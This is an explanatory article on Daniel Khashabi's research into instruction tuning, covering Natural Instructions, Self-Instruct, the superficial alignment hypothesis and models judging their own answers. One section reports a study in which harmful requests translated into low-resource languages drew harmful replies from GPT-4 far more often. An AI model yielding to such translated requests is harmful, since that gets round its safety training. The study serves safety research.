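# Daniel Khashabi on what instruction tuning achieves and where it falls short

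## Khashabi's work on instructions and his 2023 criticism of how chatbots are aligned

Daniel Khashabi is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to follow written instructions. He finished his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, was a postdoctoral fellow at the Allen Institute for AI until 2022, and then joined Johns Hopkins as an assistant professor. He and his colleagues built Natural Instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions, two collections of tasks with written instructions, and Self-Instruct, a method for using a model to write such tasks. He has since published on where instruction-following models fail. In the abstract for *Ailments of Alignment*, a talk he gave at the University of Maryland on 26 April 2023, he criticized how companies train chatbots.

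### From a base model to a chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, so it continues whatever a user types, including a request. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treats the request as a line from some random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow requests, answered in terms suited to a child, saying that people travelled to the Moon, photographed what was there and sent the photographs home for everyone to see.

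The Moon example is typical of plain GPT-3. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi, Khashabi and colleagues gave the model instructions for 119 kinds of task, without worked examples. Its output was usually irrelevant and repetitive, and it continued past the point where it should have stopped.

Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on written instructions paired with good responses. For one such pair, where the response consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the training loss is

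L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | instruction, input, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the response's next token, given the instruction, any input that comes with it (such as an article to summarise) and the response's earlier tokens. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the sum, which is the same as making the whole response, exactly as written, more probable. Wang and colleagues gave the prompt zero weight in the loss, so predicting the instruction itself did not lower their model's loss.

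The loss therefore rewards imitation. A different response that would have served the user equally well does not lower it, and if the written response contains a mistake, the model is rewarded for reproducing that mistake.

In preference training, people compare several responses to the same request. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely.

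InstructGPT went through both kinds of training, so instruction tuning alone did not produce the Moon answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure was 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt, so careful prompting of a base model closes some of the gap but leaves much of it.

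### The complaint in the 2023 abstract

Khashabi uses "aligned" to mean adapted to follow human demands, so a chatbot is aligned if it responds appropriately to what people tell it to do. Others use the word more broadly. Ouyang and colleagues also wanted their models to be honest and harmless, and many writers on AI safety use "alignment" to mean that a system has safe goals or values. A model can follow instructions without being safe. OpenAI acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, its 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, since some users will instruct it to produce something unsafe. Khashabi's "ailments" are problems with how chatbots follow instructions, and his abstract does not discuss machines with aims of their own.

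Khashabi argues that companies are in an "extraordinary arms race" to build larger and more powerful chatbots. Because market competition drives the progress, he says, the design choices behind the chatbots are often opaque, which leaves them prone to "many issues and inefficiencies". He names several issues, including the size and diversity of the human feedback and the choice of training algorithm, and then mentions unspecified concerns about where all this is heading. He says he wants to raise a broad set of questions that indirectly show the importance of academic research.

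The abstract lists questions and promises "partial results" but gives no answers, so readers cannot tell from it how much feedback Khashabi thought was enough or which algorithm he favoured.

OpenAI's own account of how it collected feedback gives some idea of why the questions were worth asking. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write responses to about 13,000 training prompts and rank responses to about 33,000, mostly in English. They wrote that this training fits GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", chiefly those contractors and the researchers who briefed them. As a check, they brought in raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI recruited the new raters through the same two suppliers, so the result is only weak evidence about what a wider population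 would prefer.

The content of the private data mattered as well. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared these versions with GPT-3 tuned on OpenAI's own demonstrations, many of which answered customers' prompts. The versions tuned on public data won 27% and 30% of the comparisons, where 50% would have been a draw. The comparisons used prompts from OpenAI's customers, which academics did not have. Testing on these prompts favours models trained on similar ones, but they are the requests that a commercial chatbot has to handle.

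In a footnote to the InstructGPT announcement, OpenAI said it had trained the models it offered to customers with a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in its paper. It said it would give details in a later publication.

This mattered to researchers, who were by then running experiments on those models. In October 2022, six months before the talk, Khashabi posted on Twitter that he found it concerning how many papers rested their main findings on the new GPT-3 models, "especially 'davinci-002'", when so little was known about their training. "How can we do scientific research on these murky foundations?" he asked. OpenAI later explained that it had tuned davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs to which raters had given the top mark. Many people outside the company had mistakenly believed that it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, the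 form of preference training in the InstructGPT paper. Anyone who had attributed a quirk of the model to reinforcement learning therefore had to reconsider.

Khashabi wrote the abstract and the post alone, but he shares responsibility for the remarks on opacity in *Self-Instruct* with six coauthors. Wang and colleagues describe the making of InstructGPT as "quite opaque" and write that the burden of understanding why such models work "now falls on academia". They had encountered this problem in their own experiments. In the main automatic test, they compared their model only with the oldest InstructGPT engine on sale, because OpenAI had trained the newer ones on recent user data that probably included the test tasks. They also depended on a closed company for their own model, which they made by tuning GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service.

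### Why companies keep the recipe to themselves

OpenAI agreed with him that competition and secrecy are linked. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the number of chips used to build it. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'*). OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate the model quickly. Sutskever added that once models could easily do great harm, safety would also require limits on information about how to make them.

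Both reasons deserve consideration. OpenAI had spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making it safer and easier to use, and a company has less reason to pay for such work if it must share the results immediately. Feedback from ChatGPT's users also went into GPT-4, and a company cannot simply publish what its users typed. The safety argument gets stronger as models become more capable, because a full recipe would help careless or malicious developers as well as professors. It applies less to what Khashabi was asking about in 2022. OpenAI eventually explained in a few lines how it had tuned davinci-002. Publishing those lines earlier would have spared researchers a false assumption and given rivals very little.

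It is less clear whether competition explains secrecy across the whole industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training methods. IBM, which sells in the same broad market, scored 95 out of 100 overall, and companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than any pressure common to all of them. Khashabi was talking about chatbots, and his diagnosis holds up reasonably well for the large consumer-facing companies, but it would not hold as a general rule about markets.

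The average score on the index also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes in how the index was compiled. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, and only 7 companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

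His second claim, that this opacity led to "issues and inefficiencies" in the chatbots themselves, has much weaker support. Secrecy plainly made it harder for outsiders to find out why a model behaved as it did, but the abstract contains no evidence that it made the models worse. Wang and colleagues were impressed by the newer InstructGPT engines, which were developed more secretively.

### What open recipes have changed

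Releasing a model's weights does not fully address the criticism. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download their flagship models, yet the three companies averaged 30 out of 100 on the transparency index. Researchers can run and probe the downloaded models, but they cannot look up what the companies trained them on.

The Allen Institute, Khashabi's former employer, has gone much further. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Three of Khashabi's co-authors on *Self-Instruct*, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, Noah Smith and Alisa Liu, are on the team. The release covers every stage after the base model: instruction tuning, then a form of preference training called direct preference optimization, which needs no separate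 reward model, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a similar release, with instruction data, preference pairs and a separate checkpoint for each stage.

Olmo 3 performed well despite being this open. Its best 32-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints in a request, compared with 86.5 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 at the same size. It trailed Qwen 3 by 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

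Other researchers are already using these releases for the kind of work that Khashabi said the murk prevented. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training, meaning all the training after the base model, changes the way models read out what they represent. It could compare only the base and finished versions of Google's Gemma 3, but it could follow the change from stage to stage in the Olmo and Apertus models. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, re-ran all three of Olmo 3's later training stages on the released data.

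A third group repeated the post-training of the older OLMo 2 and described it in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). The original run's public log was detailed enough for them to see that the Allen Institute's instruction tuning had summed the loss over the tokens in each small batch, while theirs averaged it. They also found that the original run had started from a checkpoint the institute never released.

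Money is also a limit, more so at some stages than others. Ettinger and colleagues put the final training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at market rates, and most of that went on the base model. *WildTrace*'s preference stage, on the 7-billion-parameter model, needed only eight chips, which many university groups can get. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, counts about 4.9 million chip-hours on a US government supercomputer for generating and filtering the post-training data. Those data are public, so other groups can repeat the recipe without generating them again. A group that wanted to test the effect of different data, which is close to what Khashabi was asking about human feedback, might need a supercomputer.

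An experiment on an open model such as Olmo 3 can show what a certain mix of instructions does to a model with 7 or 32 billion parameters. But outsiders can only guess whether the same holds for the leading commercial chatbots, the ones in the arms race Khashabi describes, as long as their makers keep the data and training methods secret.

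## Whether instruction tuning teaches models to do new tasks

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built a public test of whether models can learn to follow instructions. Researchers at the time usually trained a model on one task, such as answering questions about a passage, and tested it on more examples of that task. The new test measured cross-task generalization, which is harder. A model trained on some tasks had to do others that were absent from its training data, given only their instructions.

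### Natural Instructions

Researchers who build datasets often write detailed guidance for crowd workers, people they hire to do small paid jobs online. Mishra and colleagues collected the guidance behind nine datasets, mostly on question answering, and divided it into a collection of 61 small tasks called Natural Instructions. The tasks include writing a question about a passage and inventing a plausible wrong answer. Each task's instructions have up to nine parts: a title, a one-sentence prompt, a full definition, things to avoid, points of emphasis, examples of good answers, examples of bad answers, reasons why each example is good or bad, and suggestions for repairing the bad ones. Human annotators following these instructions got more than 96% of 240 test items right.

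The team trained BART, a small language model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, two from each of six categories. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between. If that sequence has L words,

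P = L / (words in the model's answer)

R = L / (words in the reference answer)

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "the film is not good" and the model writes "the film is good". Then L is 4, P is 1 and R is 0.8, so the answer scores 89 even though it means the opposite. An average ROUGE-L score over many tasks is more reliable than the score for a single answer.

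BART scored 32 on the unseen tasks with full instructions and 13 when it was trained and tested on the inputs alone. Training on more tasks improved its score on unseen tasks only when it was given instructions.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, because nobody could tell from a bare sentence whether to classify it or write a question about it. On the classification tasks, BART scored 0 without instructions, 7 with the one-sentence prompt, and 50 with the definition added. A definition specifies which labels to choose from, which helps even if the model has learned nothing from other tasks.

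The comparison with GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger than BART, is also less clear than it looks. GPT-3 scored 24 with the full instructions, below BART's 32. But when the team removed the examples of bad answers, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35. The paper lists GPT-3 as untuned, but the team used an OpenAI engine named davinci-instruct, which may already have had some instruction tuning. BART also did much worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on. When the team held every question-writing task out of training, BART scored 17 on those tasks, against 33 for GPT-3. Separate BART models trained directly on each of the 12 test tasks averaged 66, about twice what BART scored with instructions alone.

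### Super-NaturalInstructions and Tk-Instruct

*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) made the test much larger. Khashabi was the last author. The 88 contributors wrote 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. The instructions are simpler, with a definition that averages 57 words and examples of good and bad answers with short explanations. The team held out 12 whole categories of task, with 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages. They also removed from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test.

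They tuned T5, a Google base model with 11 billion parameters, on these tasks and called the result Tk-Instruct. They could then compare the same base model before and after tuning, using the same instructions, which Natural Instructions had not done. Each model in the table received a definition and two good examples.

| Model or method | Parameters | ROUGE-L, unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
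| Copying the answer from an example in the prompt | none | 28.5 |
| T5 before instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0, a T5 tuned on another public collection | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Untuned T5 scored barely higher than a baseline that only copied text. Instruction tuning doubled its score and closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained on the test tasks. Crowd workers rated answers from the tuned model, Tk-Instruct, at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases. Their ratings also ranked the methods in nearly the same order as ROUGE-L. However, Wang and colleagues warn that on tasks such as correcting grammar, a model can score well on ROUGE-L by copying its input.

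The win over InstructGPT should count for less because the test tasks came in the format that Tk-Instruct had trained on. T0's result casts more doubt on the claim that tuning teaches models to follow instructions in general. T0 started from the same base model as Tk-Instruct and also trained on many tasks, yet it gained only two points. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's training prompts were too different in style from their own. If so, tuning partly teaches a model to read one style of instruction.

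Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5 suggest the same thing. The model scored 21.2 when given only a task's name, 45.0 with a definition, 49.3 with two examples and 54.3 with both. Adding more examples or examples of bad answers didn't raise the score, and adding explanations lowered it slightly. A version tuned only on examples scored 22.4 when given only definitions, so learning to use examples had not taught it to use definitions.

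Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the team doubled the number of training tasks, and larger models also did steadily better. Training on more tasks could make up for using a smaller model. The "large" version of T5 scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the bigger 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 after training on 128. More examples of each task helped much less, and the score stopped improving at 64 per task.

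### The case that tuning mostly teaches format

If 64 examples of a task are enough, perhaps the model could nearly do the task already. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the training on raw text that produces a base model, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

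Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, 50 of them from Super-NaturalInstructions. Raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They also tended to prefer it to the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca collection. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model how to converse, and Zhou and colleagues infer that the model gained this ability in pretraining.

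In tests on a smaller model, they also found that up to 16 times more data from one source did not improve performance, but more varied prompts did. This fits the results from Super-NaturalInstructions, where more tasks helped and more examples per task did not. We can't tell from the scaling curves whether varied tasks teach a general skill of following instructions or show the model more of the formats it will need.

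In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) checked how highly a base model ranked each token in its tuned version's answers, given the same preceding text. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the two models mostly agreed, differing mainly at the starts of sentences and in stylistic words. Training all the weights changed the answers more but made them worse. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples were more factual than models fully tuned on 326 times as many.

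Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, at the scale of current open datasets, adds neither knowledge nor skills. But they tested only single-turn chat, and their method helps the base model by always having it continue an answer that the tuned model has begun. The base model may be unable to start a good answer itself, even if it can finish one.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's reply can bring its reasoning close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can hardly contain a method for solving mathematics problems, so a good start may be most of what the base model lacks.

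Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the format view into something measurable. They ask how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program, which may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. A short program means the model already had most of what the task needs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tested base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

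That is strong evidence for the format view on mathematics. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints, needed larger programs of over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), though that is still tiny beside the terabytes used in pretraining. Full post-training also reached higher scores than any program Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for a base model. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the best program scored 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, while full post-training reached 82.8% and 70.5%. However, SmolLM3's post-training data included training examples for both tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues cannot rule out that better programs exist.

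*Represented but misread* offers more direct evidence that post-training changes more than the form of a model's answers. When models judged whether an AI had written a text, post-training changed how they used the information they had about it, and their judgments got worse. The change involved weights in the early layers, well before the layers that determine the form of the answer.

### Safety training in languages with little data

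In *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), Khashabi and his co-authors translated harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. Among relevant replies, 0 to 2% were harmful in languages with plenty of training text, such as French and Chinese, compared with 25 to 38% in languages with little, such as Igbo and Urdu.

To find out why, they tuned the base model LLaMA-2 on safe responses to harmful prompts, translated so that each of ten languages had an equal amount. The rate of harmful responses fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the well-resourced languages but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the less-resourced ones. So the base model was almost equally unsafe in both groups, and the gap opened during tuning. If the examples had taught refusal from scratch, they should have worked about equally well in every language. Shen and colleagues concluded that the limitation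 comes from pretraining, where the model saw too little text in some languages for tuning to build on.

I would expect supporters of the format view to like this result, but the evidence for the cause is thin.

The team machine-translated the training data, and translation is probably worst in the languages with the least text, so the model may have learned from poorer examples in those languages. They also repeated the tuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate dropped by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

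A later paper that Khashabi also co-wrote, *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the trouble may lie partly in expressing an answer. The paper tested word translation across 108 language pairs and found that models often work out the right concept internally but fail to put it into the target language. Safety tuning may run into the same obstacle, though the paper did not test that.

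### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A base model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If fine-tuning only brought out the same ability, the two methods should have similar effects inside the model. In *IA2*, Aayush Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) tested this by giving models the same examples in prompts and through fine-tuning. They compared activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each token, and found little similarity between the two methods, especially in the middle layers. (Swaroop Mishra, who led Natural Instructions, is a different person.)

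They then trained models to imitate in-context learning before ordinary fine-tuning. In the first step, they take each training example in turn, put the others in the prompt, let the model answer and record its activations. They remove the examples from the prompt, keep the model's answer, and adjust the weights to bring the new activations A close to the recorded ones:

L = Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ(in-context)‖²

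The second step is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers.

With four examples, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 65.2% under ordinary fine-tuning to 90.4% on SST2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy much better. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 70.9% to 73.6%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. Leaving the examples in the prompt (in-context learning) did better, at 76.4%. In-context learning was also more accurate on algebra problems, at 60.4% compared with 55.3%.

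These results are evidence against treating fine-tuning as a permanent version of a good prompt. But IA2's extra training signal comes from the base model's own behaviour, so the gains show that ordinary fine-tuning left some of the base model's existing ability unused. Mishra and colleagues trained each model on one narrow task with a few examples, and tuning on hundreds of tasks may work differently.

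Pretraining could itself give models an ability to learn. In *ICL CIPHERS* (2025), Fang, Mishra and colleagues, including Khashabi, replaced some of the words in a prompt's examples with unrelated ones. Sometimes the substitution followed a fixed, reversible code, and sometimes it was irreversible. Models did better with the reversible code on all four datasets and with all six models, though the difference was small. A model that only recognised familiar tasks should have found both kinds of substitution equally hard. So even if tuning only draws out existing abilities, a tuned model might still learn a task it has never seen.

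### How to tell a new skill from a hidden one

Most of the recent evidence on whether post-training adds skills comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Instruction tuning has the model copy written answers, so the findings carry over only by analogy, but the method of testing is useful. Researchers give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

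pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably fail on a single try, but it has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 tries. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model as the number of attempts, k, grows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work showing that base models can already backtrack and check their answers, and that trained models mainly learn when to do so.

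Other groups have found exceptions. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a correct reward that gives frequent feedback can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces. But *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer is rewarded, any method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and proposes a curriculum of training problems as a remedy.

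Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the base model. Some models can already find a full solution if they try often enough, and training makes them more likely to find it. Others can carry out every step but cannot combine them, and others cannot carry out the steps at all. This would explain a good deal of the disagreement, although Qu has tested this account only on artificial tasks with three small models.

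It is also too early to dismiss supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as memorization. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the studies behind the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" differed widely in their conditions. Some trained models only briefly, and others trained them without worked reasoning.

To settle whether instruction tuning teaches new tasks, researchers would test models on tasks absent from both the pretraining and the tuning data. They would give the base model the best prompt they could find and as many attempts as the tuned model. Tuning would have added a skill if the tuned model solved problems that the base model never did, but would only have made an existing skill easier to reach if the base model solved them too. The questions would need open-ended answers, since ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right one 99.9% of the time.

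*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) warns that researchers usually cannot tell whether a behaviour was missing from the base model or just rare, and it uses a small artificial language in which they can. Olmo 3's public training data would at least let researchers search for the test tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions does not show whether tuning taught T5 new tasks, because its main comparison scored only one answer per question. Tuning raised T5's score from 30 to 62, but the untuned model might have found many of the same answers with more attempts.

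## Training on model-written instructions, and whether models can judge their own answers

Writing the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions took 88 contributors, and people asked to invent tasks tend to produce familiar ones. In *Self-Instruct*, Khashabi and his co-authors had GPT-3 write its own training data instead. This worked well enough to suggest that models could improve themselves with little human help. But to keep improving, a model may also need to tell its good answers from its bad ones and correct itself when someone points out a mistake. Khashabi's later papers found that models were much less reliable at both.

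### How Self-Instruct makes its data

Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. The procedure then has five steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or some other kind, after seeing 31 labelled examples.
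3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction. For most tasks it writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match.
4. Fixed rules remove bad or repetitive items, and the surviving instructions join the pool for the next round.
5. The team tunes the same GPT-3 model on everything that is left.

Classification tasks need their own generation order because GPT-3 otherwise mostly produced examples with one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.

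The main filter discards a new instruction if its ROUGE-L overlap with any existing one is 0.7 or more. For example, "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words in order, an overlap of 0.83, so only one could stay. Other rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that repeat the input, and identical inputs with different outputs, but no rule checks whether an answer is correct.

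### Why flawed data still helped

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One author checked 200 of the instructions, with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input was appropriate in 79% and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in only 54%.

If that 54% rate holds for the whole dataset, about 44,500 of the 82,439 examples are sound and 37,900 are flawed. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the number of sound examples could be between 39,000 and 50,000.

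Wang and colleagues found that most of the flawed examples were still in the right format or partly correct. In 38% of all examples (92% minus 54%), the instruction was valid and the errors were only in the input or output. These make up over four-fifths of the flawed examples. Training on them rewards a model for reproducing mistakes, but even a wrong answer can show it that it should respond to the request and then stop, which untuned GPT-3 rarely did. The format is probably also easier to learn than the mistakes, because it stays much the same from one example to the next while the mistakes vary.

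The mistakes still did some harm. When the team had a newer InstructGPT engine rewrite all the outputs and tuned GPT-3 on those, the share of answers with the top rating rose from 44% to 54%.

### What GPT-3 gained

The team tested the tuned model on the unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, giving it only a definition of each task. They also wrote 252 instructions like those users might give, such as requests for help with emails or code, and those who wrote them rated the answers. Yizhong Wang's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), gives the counts behind the ratings.

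| Model | ROUGE-L, unseen tasks | Acceptable answers to 252 user instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 1 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 75 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 104 |
| GPT-3 tuned with Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 161 |
| GPT-3 tuned on both of the last two | 51.6 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 173 |

Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score by 33 points, almost to the level of InstructGPT-001, the oldest of the three InstructGPT engines the team tested. On the user instructions, 64% of the tuned GPT-3's answers were acceptable, compared with 69% for InstructGPT-001, which is the 5-point gap in the paper's abstract. InstructGPT-003, the newest engine at the time, reached 88%.

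GPT-3 learned less than the 33-point gain suggests. ROUGE-L heavily penalises a model that keeps writing after it has answered. If the right answer is one word and the model writes that word and then 49 more, it scores about 4 out of 100. In the earlier tests on Super-NaturalInstructions, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 when its prompt included two worked examples as well as the definition. So it could already do many of these tasks, and much of the gain probably came from no longer needing the examples.

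The seed tasks also account for more of the improvement than the method's name suggests. Tuning GPT-3 on the 175 human-written tasks alone raised the share of top-rated answers to user instructions from zero to 31%. The tens of thousands of synthetic instructions added another 13 points, and Wang reports that the improvement almost stopped after 16,000 of them. This fits the view that tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond. But variety mattered too, because GPT-3 gave users far more acceptable answers after training on its own flawed data than after training on either collection of research tasks. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the synthetic data made those answers worse, although it raised the ROUGE-L score.

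Wang and colleagues expected the method to have three limits, none of which they measured. It may help mainly with tasks that are common in the pretraining text, leaving the model weak on unusual requests. It may work best with large models, which would put it out of reach of groups with little computing power. And a model that trains on its own text may reinforce its own biases, including stereotypes. The lopsided labels in classification tasks were a mild example, which the team could fix only because they noticed it.

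### Choosing among its own answers

Since Self-Instruct never has GPT-3 judge its own answers, an obvious next step would be to let the model keep only the good ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, a paper with Khashabi as last author, tested whether models can do that. They had a model write several answers to a question and then pick the best. For each question they compared the score of the answer it picked with that of one drawn at random:

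DG-DIFF = S(chosen) − S(random)

Both scores are averages over all the questions. If three of a model's four answers to a question are right, a random pick is right 75% of the time, and a perfect judge always picks a right answer. Both picks come from the same answers, so the difference between the scores depends only on the model's judgment.

The team tested 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite false answers, and general instructions. By their count, letting a model choose among its own answers was not reliably better than picking one at random in 54 of 56 comparisons. Some models did worse when they chose, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which fell from 42.5% to 36.6% on the mathematics problems. Longer prompts with more examples or worked reasoning did not help the Llama 2 chat models much. Instruction tuning did not reliably help, even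 though tuning collections contain many classification tasks that resemble choosing.

These results are weaker evidence for the best models. GPT-4-turbo got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right with a random draw, so choosing among its answers could have added at most 6.4 points, and it added 0.7. The statistical test also starts from the assumption that choosing is no better than a random draw, so a small real advantage could easily go undetected. The strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every task, and the team noted that the difference tended to grow with a model's ability.

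Choosing was probably hard because the wrong answers were the model's own plausible mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers to trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, the model did much better at choosing answers than at generating them.

That matters for newer studies that seem to contradict them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. They found a similar gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using real data such as basketball scores and share prices. But they asked those two models to accept a true value and reject an altered one, which is different from spotting an error the model itself has just made.

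Current models are fairly good at judging mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracy of 76.6% to 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid ones, so guessing would give 50%. However, one change of prompt lowered GPT-5.2's result by 27.3%, and the smaller open models more often accepted flawed proofs. The models were not choosing among their own answers in these tests, so the findings do not overturn the 2024 result. But that result came from models no newer than GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3, and its trend suggests that it should not be extended to today's best models without a new test.

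### Training on a model's own judgments

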